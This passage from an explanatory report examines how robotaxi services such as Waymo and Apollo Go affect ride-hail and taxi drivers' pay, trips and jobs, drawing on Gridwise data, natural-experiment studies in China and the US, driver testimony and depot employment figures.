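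Robotaxis may still have caused the longer trips by taking short city rides and leaving drivers with longer ones. Waymo's California rides averaged only 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026. Slower traffic would produce the same pattern in the data. The clearest sign of lost work is in Los Angeles, where utilisation fell by 8.6% in the September report, about three times the national decline.

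Which cities saw driver pay fall also depends on how pay is measured. In the January report, gross hourly pay and hourly base pay both fell in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Only gross pay fell in Phoenix, and only base pay fell in Austin, where bonuses and other extras evidently made up for the drop.

### Why platform fees fell

The main finding of Gridwise's autumn 2026 report, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, is that the median platform fee rate, the share of the fare that platforms keep, fell by 17.6% in the five robotaxi cities between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, while it rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. These are relative changes, so a 17.6% fall would take a fee rate of 17% down to 14%.

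Gridwise's fee rates are well below the 30% in the earlier $20 example, probably because they cover only what the platform keeps after paying for insurance. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* gives falling insurance costs as one likely reason for higher platform fees, which makes sense only if the fee excludes insurance costs.

The platforms' median fee per trip fell from $2.61 to $2.25 in the five robotaxi cities and rose from about $2.97 to $3.54 elsewhere. The gap grew by 93 cents, of which 57 cents came from the higher fees elsewhere. Any explanation therefore has to cover why platforms raised fees elsewhere as well as why they lowered them in the robotaxi cities.

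Platforms may be paying to keep drivers. In the robotaxi cities, bonus pay rose from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip while incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18, a combined increase of 70 cents. The large incentive cuts in the September report therefore look less severe, since by 2026 bonuses had more than replaced the incentives. A 36-cent fall in fees could cover about half of the increase. The rest must have come from riders, lower base pay or savings on other costs.

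San Francisco fits this explanation best. The median fee rate there fell from 19.0% to 10.2%, and the median fee from $3.10 to $1.64, while the median fare stayed at $16.95. Since fares didn't fall, the $1.46 per trip that the platforms gave up must have gone to drivers or to insurance, taxes and other charges.

But the platforms may not have given San Francisco's drivers a larger raise than drivers elsewhere. Across the US, drivers' gross pay per trip rose 7.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while median fares rose 10.3% at Uber and 7.1% at Lyft. Suppose a San Francisco driver was getting $12 per trip and received the same 7.6% raise, or 91 cents. If competition from Waymo kept the platforms from raising fares, their fee would have to fall by 91 cents. Waymo would then be benefiting riders by holding down fares, without getting drivers a larger raise.

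If platforms are paying to keep drivers, hourly pay in San Francisco should rise faster than in cities without robotaxis, whereas if Waymo is only holding down fares, it should rise at about the same rate. The flat fare also needs explaining, because Uber's and Lyft's quoted prices for the Bay Area rose in Obi's 2025 data, although holiday demand may account for part of the increase.

Comparing the five cities weakens both explanations. YipitData, a market research company, estimates Waymo's share of gross bookings, meaning the total that riders spend on ride-hailing. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, relays its estimates for June 2026:

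| City | Change in median platform fee rate, 2024 to 2026 | Waymo's share of bookings, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −46.3% | 15% |
| Atlanta | −28.7% | – |
| Austin | −18.4% | – |
| Phoenix | −12.9% | 16% |
| Los Angeles | −3.3% | 15% |

Waymo had almost the same share in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, but the fee rate fell by nearly half in San Francisco and hardly at all in Los Angeles. The fee rate fell more than twice as much in Atlanta as in Phoenix, although Waymo has fewer than half as many cars in Atlanta and Uber dispatches them through its own app. Robotaxis may be one reason for the lower fees, but local factors must matter at least as much.

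### Quarterly pay and net pay

A driver can earn more in a quarter without earning more per hour:

*quarterly pay = gross hourly pay × hours worked in the quarter*

According to the September report, San Francisco's hourly pay had fallen 6.9% by July 2025. National hourly pay rose 7.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.41. If San Francisco's hourly pay rose by the same percentage after July 2025, it would have been back at its 2024 level by that quarter, and drivers would have had to work 16% more hours to earn 16% more per quarter. Hourly pay in San Francisco may well have risen faster, but the increase in quarterly earnings alone isn't evidence that driving there pays better.

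Average earnings can also rise because low-earning drivers leave. If five full-time drivers each earn $9,000 a quarter and five occasional drivers each earn $2,000, the average is $5,500. If two of the occasional drivers quit, the average rises 16% to $6,375, even though none of the remaining drivers earns more.

In Los Angeles, by contrast, Gridwise found that drivers have worked less and been paid less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026). This is a loss for drivers who wanted more hours but couldn't get enough trips, but it matters less for any who cut back because they found better work. Gridwise's 2025 report had already found monthly gross pay falling in several robotaxi cities, according to The Urban Legend's *Waymo, Uber and the new job market on the road* (2026), but monthly pay also depends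 on both hourly pay and hours worked.

Gridwise's pay figures are all gross, so their percentage falls understate the fall in what drivers keep after expenses. In Audacy's *Lyft, Uber drivers rally in LA*, Lyft puts its drivers' median pay at $30.68 an hour gross and $23.46 after expenses. If gross pay fell by 6.9%, as in San Francisco, and expenses stayed the same, a driver would keep $21.34 an hour, 9% less.

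Uber told Audacy that its drivers make about $33 per "utilized hour", which excludes time spent waiting for a request. If 60% of a driver's hours on the app are utilized, the driver makes $19.80 per hour on the app.

### Waymo's share and drivers' losses

YipitData's estimate of Waymo's share of rides in San Francisco fell from 27% in June 2025, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025), to 15% a year later. Waymo gave 50% more rides in California in September 2026 than in September 2025, so the two estimates probably cover different areas. As Darth Sahara points out, Waymo has kept expanding its service area, which changes the market in which YipitData measures its share. Waymo can have a large share of rides in the city centre but a small share across the whole Bay Area.

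The June 2026 shares were also slightly below Waymo's recent peaks of 16% in San Francisco, 17% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. Waymo had halted freeway rides that spring and may have lost some longer, more expensive trips as a result.

Waymo can take a 15% share without drivers losing 15% of their work, because some of its riders would otherwise have taken a bus, driven their own car or stayed at home. Suppose riders in a city spent $100 million a year on ride-hailing before Waymo arrived. If Waymo takes 15% of the market and the market doesn't grow, spending on rides with drivers falls to $85 million. At the same share, Waymo would have to expand the market by almost 18%, to $117.6 million, to leave drivers' total fares where they would have been without it.

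YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) offers some evidence of this kind of growth. It used emailed receipts to follow 268 Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix who first tried Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025, and compared them with 9,493 Uber riders in the same markets who never used the app.

| Average rides per person in six months | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change |
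|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo adopters, all services | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11.0% |
| Non-adopters, all services | 12.9 | 11.4 | −11.6% |

Uber trips fell by 13.8% among the adopters and 13.2% among the others. At face value, this means that almost all the adopters' Waymo rides were in addition to the Uber rides they would have taken without Waymo.

However, anyone who tried a new ride-hailing app in late 2025 was still taking rides then, while the comparison group includes people who had moved away, bought a car or stopped going out. So the adopters' Uber trips might have fallen by much less than 13% without Waymo, which would mean Waymo did replace some of them. The adopters had also taken 72% more Uber trips than the comparison group in early 2025. YipitData describes the results as associations and warns that they may not apply to later Waymo riders.

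### What Uber and Lyft report

Uber has become more confident about robotaxis over time. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called faster growth in markets with autonomous vehicles a "good signal" but thought it too early to judge the effect on the whole business (Sherwood News, *Uber says it’s doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles*). By February 2026 he was telling investors that demand for Uber was growing in robotaxi cities, even where the cars weren't on its app (Axios, *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026)). In May he said that he saw no effect from Waymo's launches, that drivers earned more in robotaxi areas and that more of them were joining (Jain (2026), *Uber CEO Says Waymo Rollout ‘Not Impacting’ Business*).

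These claims can be true even if each driver gets less work per hour. If Uber's human-driven trips grow by 10% and its drivers' total hours by 15%, trips per hour fall by 4.3%. "Higher earnings" could also mean that drivers earn more in San Francisco than in smaller cities, as they probably did before robotaxis arrived.

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026) quotes Uber investor documents that list Austin and Atlanta among the company's fastest-growing US markets and credit robotaxis with enlarging San Francisco's overall ride-hailing market. Uber didn't pick Austin and Atlanta at random, and a company has good reason to launch a new service where demand is already growing, so robotaxis may not have caused the growth there. Uber also has a strong interest in persuading shareholders that Waymo isn't a threat.

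Anthony Perez, a policy manager at Waymo, made a weaker claim at a New York conference, saying that after five years of Waymo in Phoenix "the drivers didn't disappear". That is true, but drivers can keep working while earning less.

Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, also predicts that robotaxis will expand the market. A bigger market helps drivers only if they get some of the extra trips. Jon Alferness, who used to run Lyft's ride-hailing business, told The Urban Legend that the company had been very interested in not having to pay drivers.

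### Jobs and pay at San Francisco's taxi firms

Employment at San Francisco's taxi and limousine firms grew by 7% in 2024 and total pay by 14%, according to official figures reported in The Economist's *The economics of self-driving taxis* (2025). Pay per worker therefore rose by about 6.5%. The number of ordinary taxi trips was about the same as a year earlier.

These numbers probably contain little information about Uber and Lyft drivers. Official counts of jobs at firms usually cover only employees, and the platforms treat their drivers as independent contractors. The category may also include office staff at transport companies, whose pay would raise the total without any driver earning more.

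The year 2024 is also too early to show much. Waymo had about 1% of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending two years after its 2021 launch, and its share began to grow in early 2024, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025). The figures make an immediate collapse in taxi jobs unlikely, but most of Waymo's growth came later.

### Why the pay data can't isolate robotaxis

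Gridwise says its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors. Its January data come from a collection of more than 800 million trips, but the sample may still not be representative. Drivers who install an app to track their earnings may work longer hours and choose trips more carefully than others. Drivers who quit because of low pay also drop out of the data, which makes drivers as a group look better off.

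The national benchmark is uncertain too. Gridwise found that national hourly pay rose by about 2% in late 2025, but The Rideshare Guy reports that average hourly earnings fell by 2% in 2025 in a dataset that includes food delivery workers. Measured against the second figure, San Francisco and Phoenix would have done slightly better than the country, and Los Angeles would have lagged by less than two percentage points instead of more than five.

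In the same figures, earnings fell in 12 of 15 large metropolitan areas. Only five cities had robotaxis, so earnings also fell in at least seven areas without them. With so few robotaxi cities, a bad year for tourism or a surge of new drivers in one or two of them could produce the differences that Gridwise found.

Changes in the mix of rides add to the problem. Premium rides grew from 14.0% to 20.1% of Uber's trips nationally between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. If they grew faster in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, average pay per trip would also rise faster in San Francisco, even if pay for ordinary rides stayed the same.

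Drivers' own reports don't yet supply the missing data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that the Atlanta drivers' union blames Waymo for lower pay but has collected no hard data.

### What data would settle the question

Darth Sahara argues that researchers need data on drivers' trips, active hours, utilisation and real hourly earnings in the same areas where they measure Waymo's share. City-wide averages would still hide a lot of variation between drivers, because a driver in central San Francisco competes with hundreds of robotaxis and one in a distant suburb competes with none.

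The most useful records would follow the same drivers, including those who quit, from before a robotaxi launch to well after it. They would combine each driver's Uber and Lyft hours, so that time waiting with both apps open counts only once. They would also include the driver's car costs and split each fare into driver pay, platform fee, insurance and taxes. In San Francisco, that split would show how much of the $1.46 went to drivers.

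Researchers could use these records to check whether drivers' trips fell more inside Waymo's service area than just outside it. If pay per hour rose inside the area while empty time fell, that would suggest the incentive effect, in which robotaxis make each driver more useful to the platform. If the platforms raised bonuses only where drivers were leaving, that would suggest they were paying drivers to stay.

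Uber and Lyft already hold most of this information, apart from drivers' costs and what drivers earn on the rival app. Researchers without this information have to estimate the causal effect from differences in when and where robotaxis arrived.

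## Natural experiments on drivers' income and riders' demand

Robotaxis reach some districts years before others, and a rider who asks for one doesn't always get one. Economists can treat these chance differences as natural experiments, because they produce comparable groups without a planned trial. Using Chinese data, one team found that taxi drivers' income fell after robotaxis arrived, and another found that riders who had taken a robotaxi went on to take more rides with human drivers too.

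### Comparing two changes

Suppose taxi drivers in one district earn $200 a day before robotaxis arrive and $170 afterwards. Part of that fall may have nothing to do with robotaxis, and drivers in a similar district without them give an idea of how much:

| Average daily income | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with robotaxis | $200 | $170 | −$30 |
| District without robotaxis | $180 | $170 | −$10 |

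*effect of robotaxis = change where they arrived − change where they did not*

The effect here is −$20 a day, or 10.5% of the $190 that drivers in the first district would otherwise have earned. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that drivers' incomes in the two districts would have changed by the same amount without robotaxis, even if they started at different levels. Researchers usually check whether incomes in the two groups followed similar trends before the launch. Similar trends make the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because nobody can observe what would have happened after the launch date without robotaxis.

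A comparison group is important in China because many drivers were already getting less work. KrASIA's *Does autonomous driving solve the ride-hailing industry’s woes or make them worse* reports that the number of ride-hail driver certificates more than tripled between May 2020 and December 2023, to 6.57 million, while monthly orders stayed at around 800 million from 2021 to 2023. In Guangzhou, drivers' average daily orders fell from 14.2 to 12.2 between December 2023 and May 2024. A researcher who only compared income before and after a robotaxi launch that spring would have mistaken the effect of too many drivers for an effect of robotaxis.

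The comparison also requires that robotaxis not affect the income of drivers in the second district. Income there would also fall if drivers left the first district to look for work in the second. If this accounts for $4 of the $10 fall in the second district, robotaxis cost drivers in the first district $24 a day, $4 more than the method estimates.

### Taxi drivers' income in Wuhan

Yu et al. (2026) applied the method to taxi drivers in Wuhan, using more than 200,000 daily observations of their income. They estimate that the introduction of Apollo Go reduced the drivers' average daily income by 10.9% in the short run, probably because demand for taxis fell. They also surveyed the drivers and found that robotaxis lengthened their working hours, increased their stress, lowered their job satisfaction and encouraged them to look for other work.

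If drivers work longer hours and earn 10.9% less in total, their hourly income has fallen by more than 10.9%. With 5% longer hours, for example, it would be down 15%. If the income figure is gross, the percentage loss after car costs would be larger.

The survey is weaker evidence than the income data. Drivers who blame robotaxis for a bad year may blame them for their stress as well, and a survey of working drivers leaves out anyone who has quit.

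With 200,000 observations, chance is unlikely to explain the fall in income, but a large sample doesn't correct for a poor comparison group. Taxi drivers elsewhere in Wuhan would share the city's economy and weather, but they might face new competition from drivers avoiding the robotaxis. Drivers in another city wouldn't face that competition, but their incomes could have risen or fallen for local reasons.

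The fall is also surprisingly large for the size of the service in 2024. Apollo Go was getting about 3,900 orders a day in Wuhan and might reach 16,800, or 4.3% of the total, by the end of the year, according to China Policy's *Social science scholars against robotaxi over unemployment*. Fortune (2024) reports that Wuhan had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers. Even if all 16,800 orders replaced taxi trips, each driver would have lost only 0.7 trips a day on average. That would be 10.9% of a driver's work only if the driver made six or seven trips a day.

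So at 2024 volumes, lost trips alone probably can't explain a 10.9% fall in income for every taxi driver in the city. They are a more plausible explanation for drivers in the areas with the most robotaxis. TechNode's *Baidu shares surge on growth prospects of robotaxi business* (2024) reports that taxi drivers there complained that passengers had become hard to find. Lower fares at competing ride-hailing services could have added to the loss, and something else may also have reduced these drivers' income at the same time.

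### How far the Wuhan result applies elsewhere

Apollo Go's fares were very low. *The effect of technological innovation on taxi-driver profession*, a Chinese study of public opinion about the service, dates its large-scale commercial operation in Wuhan to May 2024 and notes its competitive pricing. Fortune reports that a trip of almost 10 kilometres cost about 14 yuan, or $2. In July 2024, the *Qianjiang Evening News* printed another rider's bill for a trip of 9.2 kilometres. A discount of 37.54 yuan reduced the fare from 54.77 yuan to 17.23, or 31% of the full price.

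Baidu was losing money at these prices. Reuters' *China’s drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers* cites an estimate that Apollo Go lost almost $11,000 a year on each car in Wuhan, or about $30 a day. If each car gave 15 rides a day (an illustrative figure), Apollo Go would have had to charge about $2 more per ride to break even, roughly doubling the price of the 14-yuan trip.

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in China, 16 of them with Apollo Go. Low cost was one of the main reasons they first tried one, along with curiosity and recommendations from people they knew. The interviewees were all under 30, so older riders may have had other reasons.

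Apollo Go would presumably have taken fewer passengers from taxis at full fares, so the 10.9% may overstate the effect an unsubsidised service of the same size would have had in 2024. It may still be a reasonable guide to later years, because cheaper cars could eventually make the same fares possible without a subsidy, and a larger fleet would take more trips.

San Francisco is a different case because Waymo's fares there have been higher than Uber's and its rollout was slower. Lin, Dong and Tang (2025) found in *How Urban Planning and Governance Reshape Future Mobility* that Apollo Go expanded faster in Wuhan than Waymo did in San Francisco and covered a larger area. They attribute this more to government support and business models than to technology. A slow rollout gives drivers more time to find other work before they lose much income.

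Compared with ride-hail drivers, taxi drivers would probably take more of the loss as lower income, because a full-time taxi driver with a contract to rent the car can't stop driving as easily as someone who drives for Uber a few evenings a week.

Apollo Go's suspension of service in Wuhan for about four months in 2026 may also have created a natural experiment on the effect of removing robotaxis. If robotaxis were still lowering taxi income by 10.9%, the suspension should have raised it by about 12% relative to similar cities. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China also stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars. That should have slowed fleet growth in other cities and made them a steadier comparison.

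### What riders did after a robotaxi ride

*Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies riders on a large Asian ride-hailing platform that added robotaxis in one district of a major Chinese city in May 2022. The platform did not announce the robotaxis in advance and charged about the same as for an ordinary ride. Riders in the district could request a robotaxi, a human driver or both. When someone requested both, the platform sent whichever car suited its matching at that moment, regardless of who the rider was.

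Shen and colleagues compared 5,813 riders who got at least one robotaxi with 9,407 who had requested both kinds of car but never got a robotaxi. They followed both groups from four months before the launch to four months after it. Riders who had used a robotaxi took 23.2% more rides a week in total and 10.2% more regular rides, meaning rides for which they hadn't selected the robotaxi option.

Most of these people used the platform less than once a week, so the percentages correspond to small numbers:

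| Change in weekly rides per 1,000 robotaxi users | In the robotaxi district | Elsewhere | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rides | +209 | −33 | +175 |
| Regular rides | +105 | −33 | +71 |

The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. The other 104 extra rides came from requests that included the robotaxi option, and some of those may also have gone to human drivers.

The assignment was close to random for a single request, but less so over four months, because people who made more requests had more chances to get a robotaxi. If each request had a 20% chance of getting one, someone who made ten requests would have an 89% chance of joining the robotaxi group. That group could therefore contain more people who happened to be travelling more that summer. Checking that the groups followed similar trends before May wouldn't reveal this.

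In one reassuring check, Shen and colleagues found that people who later got a robotaxi took no more regular rides than the comparison group between the launch and their first robotaxi ride. But when they used similar riders who had never requested a robotaxi as the comparison group, the overall increase in regular rides shrank to 17 per 1,000 riders and was no longer statistically significant. The increase inside the district shrank to 61 per 1,000 but remained significant. The evidence for more regular rides in the district is therefore fairly good, while the overall figure of 10.2% depends on the comparison group.

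### Riders who switch between platforms

Some of the growth came from rival platforms. Shen and colleagues could identify riders who also booked through Gaode, a Chinese map app that sends one request to many ride-hailing platforms. After using a robotaxi, these riders took 146 more regular rides per 1,000 people each week inside the district and 143 fewer outside it, so their total regular rides hardly changed. They also made more of their requests through the platform's own app inside the district and fewer outside it.

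Shen and colleagues suggest that people who have tried a robotaxi feel its absence as a loss and think less of the platform where it can't offer one. Rival platforms would then lose riders inside the district and gain some outside it.

Riders who seemed to use only the platform's own app took 80 more regular rides per 1,000 people in the district, with no clear change elsewhere. They also used the service on more days and from more places. Shen and colleagues read this as growth in ride-hailing as a whole. But they acknowledge that they couldn't see whether these riders used other aggregators, so some of the apparent growth may have come from rivals.

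A made-up market with two platforms shows how drivers can gain on one platform while drivers as a whole lose:

| Rides per day | Before | After platform A adds robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A, human drivers | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Platform A, robotaxis | 0 | 150 |
| Platform B, human drivers | 1,000 | 880 |
| All rides | 2,000 | 2,080 |
| All rides with human drivers | 2,000 | 1,930 |

The market grows by 4%. Platform A's drivers get 5% more rides, but platform B's drivers get 12% fewer, and drivers on the two platforms together lose 3.5% of their rides. Robotaxis would appear to create work for drivers if a researcher had only platform A's records.

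### Can both results be right?

The findings of Yu et al. and Shen et al. are compatible because the studies measured different things. Yu et al. measured taxi drivers' income, which reflects every passenger who switched to a robotaxi and every fare cut that followed. Shen et al. compared two groups of willing riders in the same market. If robotaxis lowered fares or made drivers scarce across the district, both groups would be affected, so the comparison wouldn't detect the change.

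The gain for drivers on the platform was also tiny. An extra 71 regular rides a week per 1,000 robotaxi users comes to about 410 a week for all 5,813 users. At Guangzhou's 12 orders per driver a day, that is enough work for about five drivers. The platform had few robotaxis and didn't add many during the study, so the study is weak evidence of what happens when robotaxis take a large share of trips.

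Drivers' prospects may depend on whether their platform offers the robotaxis. Wuhan's taxi drivers did not benefit from Apollo Go's popularity. Uber and Lyft drivers in San Francisco are in a similar position because Waymo has its own app there. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber's drivers could get some of the extra rides from people who open the app hoping for a robotaxi, while Lyft's drivers could lose riders. US pay data for late 2025 are consistent with this, since hourly pay fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles but not in Austin or Atlanta. The advantage could disappear when Waymo launches its own app in those two cities.

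### When Uber was the new competitor

Taxi drivers had already faced a similar change when Uber arrived. In *Drivers of Disruption*, a working paper from the University of Oxford's Martin School, Berger, Chen and Frey (2017) used the differences in when Uber reached American cities to study its effect on taxi drivers. In census survey data from the 50 largest metropolitan areas between 2009 and 2015, the hourly earnings of wage-employed drivers fell by up to 10% after Uber arrived, relative to cities without it.

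Total employment seemed to rise by about 8%, but the estimate was imprecise, and the data were consistent with anything from a 6% fall to a 24% rise. The Oxford Martin School (2017) announced that the number of self-employed drivers had risen by almost 50%, but that estimate was even less precise and wasn't statistically significant either. The published version, Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), still reports a fall in earnings of about 10% and finds no significant effect on how much taxi drivers worked.

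Uber tended to enter large, growing cities first, which could distort such comparisons. Berger and his co-authors therefore also compared taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers in the same cities, whom Uber didn't affect, and got similar results. Daniels, who also used the timing of Uber's arrival, found that employment fell by 8.7% among taxi drivers but rose by 5.5% across all industries. That rise seems far too large for Uber to have caused, and some of it probably reflects cities that were growing anyway.

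The fall in earnings after Uber's arrival is close to the fall in Wuhan, although one is measured hourly and the other daily. The employment result is a poor guide to how robotaxis would affect employment. Uber took passengers from taxi drivers but needed other drivers to carry them, and the census category probably included some of those new drivers. Robotaxis create depot and remote-assistance jobs, but far fewer than the driving jobs they replace.

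### Drivers who leave before robotaxis arrive

Workers may also react before they lose any income. Salman (2025), in *End of the Road*, studied the commercial driving licences that truck drivers need, while self-driving trucks were still rare. In California postcodes where Waymo had begun carrying passengers, the share of licensed drivers with a commercial licence fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point compared with other postcodes in the same county.

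Waymo chose where to operate, and truck drivers may have been leaving those areas for other reasons, such as expensive housing. Salman therefore looked at New York State, where Waymo had no service, and used Facebook data to measure how many friends people in each postcode had in robotaxi areas. Where these ties were one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between postcodes), the commercial share fell by 0.23 percentage points, or 9% of its average. Ties to cities without robotaxis had no significant effect.

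Salman explains the decision by comparing what two jobs are worth over a working life. In simplified form:

*value of a job = yearly wage / (interest rate + yearly risk that the job disappears)*

At 5% interest, a safe job that pays $55,000 a year is worth $1.1 million. Trucking at $60,000 would be worth $1.2 million if it were equally safe, but a yearly risk of only 0.5% of losing the job reduces that to about $1.09 million. A newcomer would then choose the safe job. Someone who already drives a truck would stay if switching cost more than about $9,000. This fits Salman's finding that the response was stronger among younger drivers.

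The drivers who stayed in trucking worked longer hours and took out fewer mortgages, perhaps because they wanted savings in case they lost their jobs. Wuhan's taxi drivers also worked longer hours, but they had already lost income.

Drivers who quit before the launch can bias a difference-in-differences estimate. In the first example, suppose some drivers quit in the months before the launch, which raises the daily income of those who remain from $200 to $205. If income then falls to $170, the estimated loss is $25 a day, although these drivers earn only $20 a day less than they would have without robotaxis. The estimate also leaves out whatever the drivers who quit early gave up.

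Ride-hail drivers have less reason than truck drivers to leave the job early. They don't need to train for a commercial truck licence, and unless they are about to take out a car loan, they can wait to see whether their pay falls before quitting.

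## Interviews, surveys and union reports: drivers' losses, new jobs and proposed remedies

Drivers notice a month of low pay long before it appears in statistics. They can also describe what pay records leave out, such as how they financed the car, how tiring the extra hours are and what other work they could get. But drivers with a grievance are more likely to speak up, and those who have quit are hard to find, so testimony can't show how many drivers lose income or how much a typical driver loses.

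### What drivers in Atlanta report

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union took its complaints to the city council in August 2026. According to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, drivers have told the union that they have earned less, had fewer trips and waited longer between trips since Waymo's service began there in June 2025. Liza Ramsey, who spoke for the union, said it has no aggregated data on the fall in income. Its members share anecdotes and screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group. Ramsey said higher costs for fuel, insurance and maintenance could also be contributing to the fall.

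Higher car costs can feel to drivers much like lost trips. In the earlier $20 example, the driver has $10 left after $4 in car costs. If those costs rise by 15%, the driver keeps $9.40, the same as if gross pay had fallen by 4.3%. The screenshots could help distinguish higher costs from lost trips, because platforms' earnings screens generally show pay before the driver's expenses. But drivers have more reason to post a bad week than an ordinary one, so the union would need every week's screenshots from the same drivers, starting before June 2025.

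Gridwise found no fall in drivers' gross hourly pay in Atlanta in late 2025. Pay may have fallen since, and drivers who can't get enough hours will earn less per month even at the same hourly rate. Longer waits should lower hourly pay, though, unless each trip pays more.

Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, said in June 2026 that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect the earnings of those already there. Drivers' pay could therefore stay steady even as robotaxis take trips, because fewer drivers share the remaining ones. People who would otherwise have become drivers lose that work, and they are unlikely to be in the union's WhatsApp group or on Gridwise's app.

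### Complaints in Wuhan

In 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan, Wuhan Jianshe Automotive Passenger Transportation, signed a statement protesting that technology was making "the lower class hungry" and called for more limits on where robotaxis could operate, Fortune reported. The company presumably had its own revenue to protect as well as its drivers' income. In July of that year, discussion of robotaxis and job losses reached the top of social media searches in China, according to Reuters.

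Wuhan's government didn't respond to repeated questions about jobs, and the national industry ministry declined to comment. Economists told Reuters that the government might slow the robotaxi rollout because ride-hailing provides last-resort work in a weak economy. Service in Wuhan stopped for four months in 2026 because of a system failure at Apollo Go, not because of drivers' complaints.

Drivers disagreed about the danger. Liu Yi, 36, had started driving part-time that year when construction work slowed, and predicted that "everyone will go hungry". Feng Zhengming, who drove for Didi, thought robots were less flexible than people, and some other drivers weren't worried about the number of robotaxis operating then. Each may have been right about their own part of the city. The 10.9% fall in taxi drivers' income that Yu et al. estimated is an average and could combine heavy losses in some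 districts with none in others.

### Who has the most to lose

Most people who drive for Uber do so part-time. Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) reports that 61% of its drivers and couriers worldwide use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week and 85% for fewer than 40. The remaining 15%, who work 40 hours or more, do a larger share of the driving. If the three groups averaged 8, 28 and 45 hours a week (illustrative figures), the 15% would supply 37% of all hours. Some drivers who look part-time on one app work full-time across two.

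Truslow and Higgins argue that if robotaxis serve only the steady part of demand, the minority of drivers who work full-time will lose the most. Suppose a driver works ten peak and 30 off-peak hours a week and earns $20 an hour after car costs. If robotaxis cut off-peak earnings to $14 an hour, the driver's weekly income falls from $800 to $620. A student who drives only the ten peak hours loses nothing at first, but will earn less if full-time drivers respond by working more evenings.

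The hours drivers can work matter too. A parent who drives 15 hours a week while the children are at school works part-time but entirely off-peak, and may be unable to switch to evenings. Uber similarly argues that drivers who rely most on flexibility will suffer disproportionately where robotaxis run only on their operators' own apps.

Debt makes a fall in pay harder to absorb. A driver who earns $3,200 a month after fuel, insurance and repairs, and pays $700 a month on a car loan, has $2,500 left to live on. If the $3,200 falls by 10%, the amount left to live on falls by 13%. Selling the car may not clear the debt, because a new car can lose value faster than its owner repays the loan.

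How much a driver loses also depends on what other work is available. In China, many people had turned to ride-hailing because other jobs were scarce. Wang Guoqiang, a 63-year-old driver in Wuhan, asked Reuters, "If you kill off this industry, what is left for them to do?"

People who have never driven for a platform may also lose a source of temporary work. Uber describes platform work as a safety net, particularly for women, caregivers and people from lower-income communities. Someone who loses a warehouse job can drive for a few months while looking for another. If robotaxis replace drivers, people in many other occupations would become less secure, especially in a recession. This loss wouldn't appear in drivers' pay data and would be mostly absent from drivers' own accounts.

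### New jobs at depots and in remote assistance

Some former drivers now look after robotaxis. In *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, Landymore (2026) relays Business Insider's interviews with workers at a Lyft-run Waymo depot in Nashville. Chauncy Thompson inspects, charges and cleans the cars and checks their tyre pressure. He strongly prefers this to driving, partly because the hours are consistent. Jonathan Baines, who drove for Lyft for more than a decade, misses talking to passengers but likes the new work more. Lyft arranged the interviews, so they probably didn't include its unhappiest workers.

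Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed an anonymous contractor whose work at Waymo's depots in San Francisco included cleaning human faeces out of the cars. The magazine that published the interview calls robotaxis "job stealers", so it had no more reason than Lyft to look for a typical worker. Neither depot job seems to have been with Waymo itself.

Kaplan and her co-authors expect the jobs that remain to pay more than driving. An employee earning $20 an hour is also better off than a driver who earns $20 an hour after car costs, because US employers pay half of the payroll taxes that independent contractors pay in full. For many drivers, the schedule may be a bigger obstacle than the pay. Fixed shifts suited Thompson, but they would not suit someone who drives while the children are at school.

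There are also few of these jobs. Waymo and Lyft planned to open another Nashville depot in October 2026, Waymo's largest so far, with about 70 full-time workers, half of them former ride-hail drivers. If it serves 200 cars (an assumption), the comparison looks like this:

| Work | Full-time jobs per robotaxi |
|---|---|
| Driving that the robotaxi replaces | 2 |
| Depot work | 0.35 |
| Remote assistance, at Waymo's staffing in February 2026 | 0.10 |

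The figure of two driving jobs comes from the mileage in the earlier cost comparison. Uber estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, which is consistent with two jobs if drivers average 20 hours a week. The new jobs in the table equal about 23% of the old ones, just below the 24% to 43% that Kaplan and her co-authors estimated. The figure would be higher if it included the crews who recover stranded cars, and it would be 40% if the depot served only 100 cars. Uber thinks new jobs are unlikely to absorb most of the drivers affected.

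Depot workers have to be near the cars, but remote agents can work anywhere, and about half of Waymo's are in the Philippines. For a fleet of 4,000 cars, moving those jobs to the US would create roughly 200 positions. If all of the fleet's rides would otherwise have had human drivers, the fleet replaces about 8,000 full-time driving jobs.

### Where the proposals stand

Most of the proposed remedies had not become law by late 2026:

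| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Fleet cap, mileage fee, retraining money, right to organise | Committee rejected the bill on 12 November 2026 |
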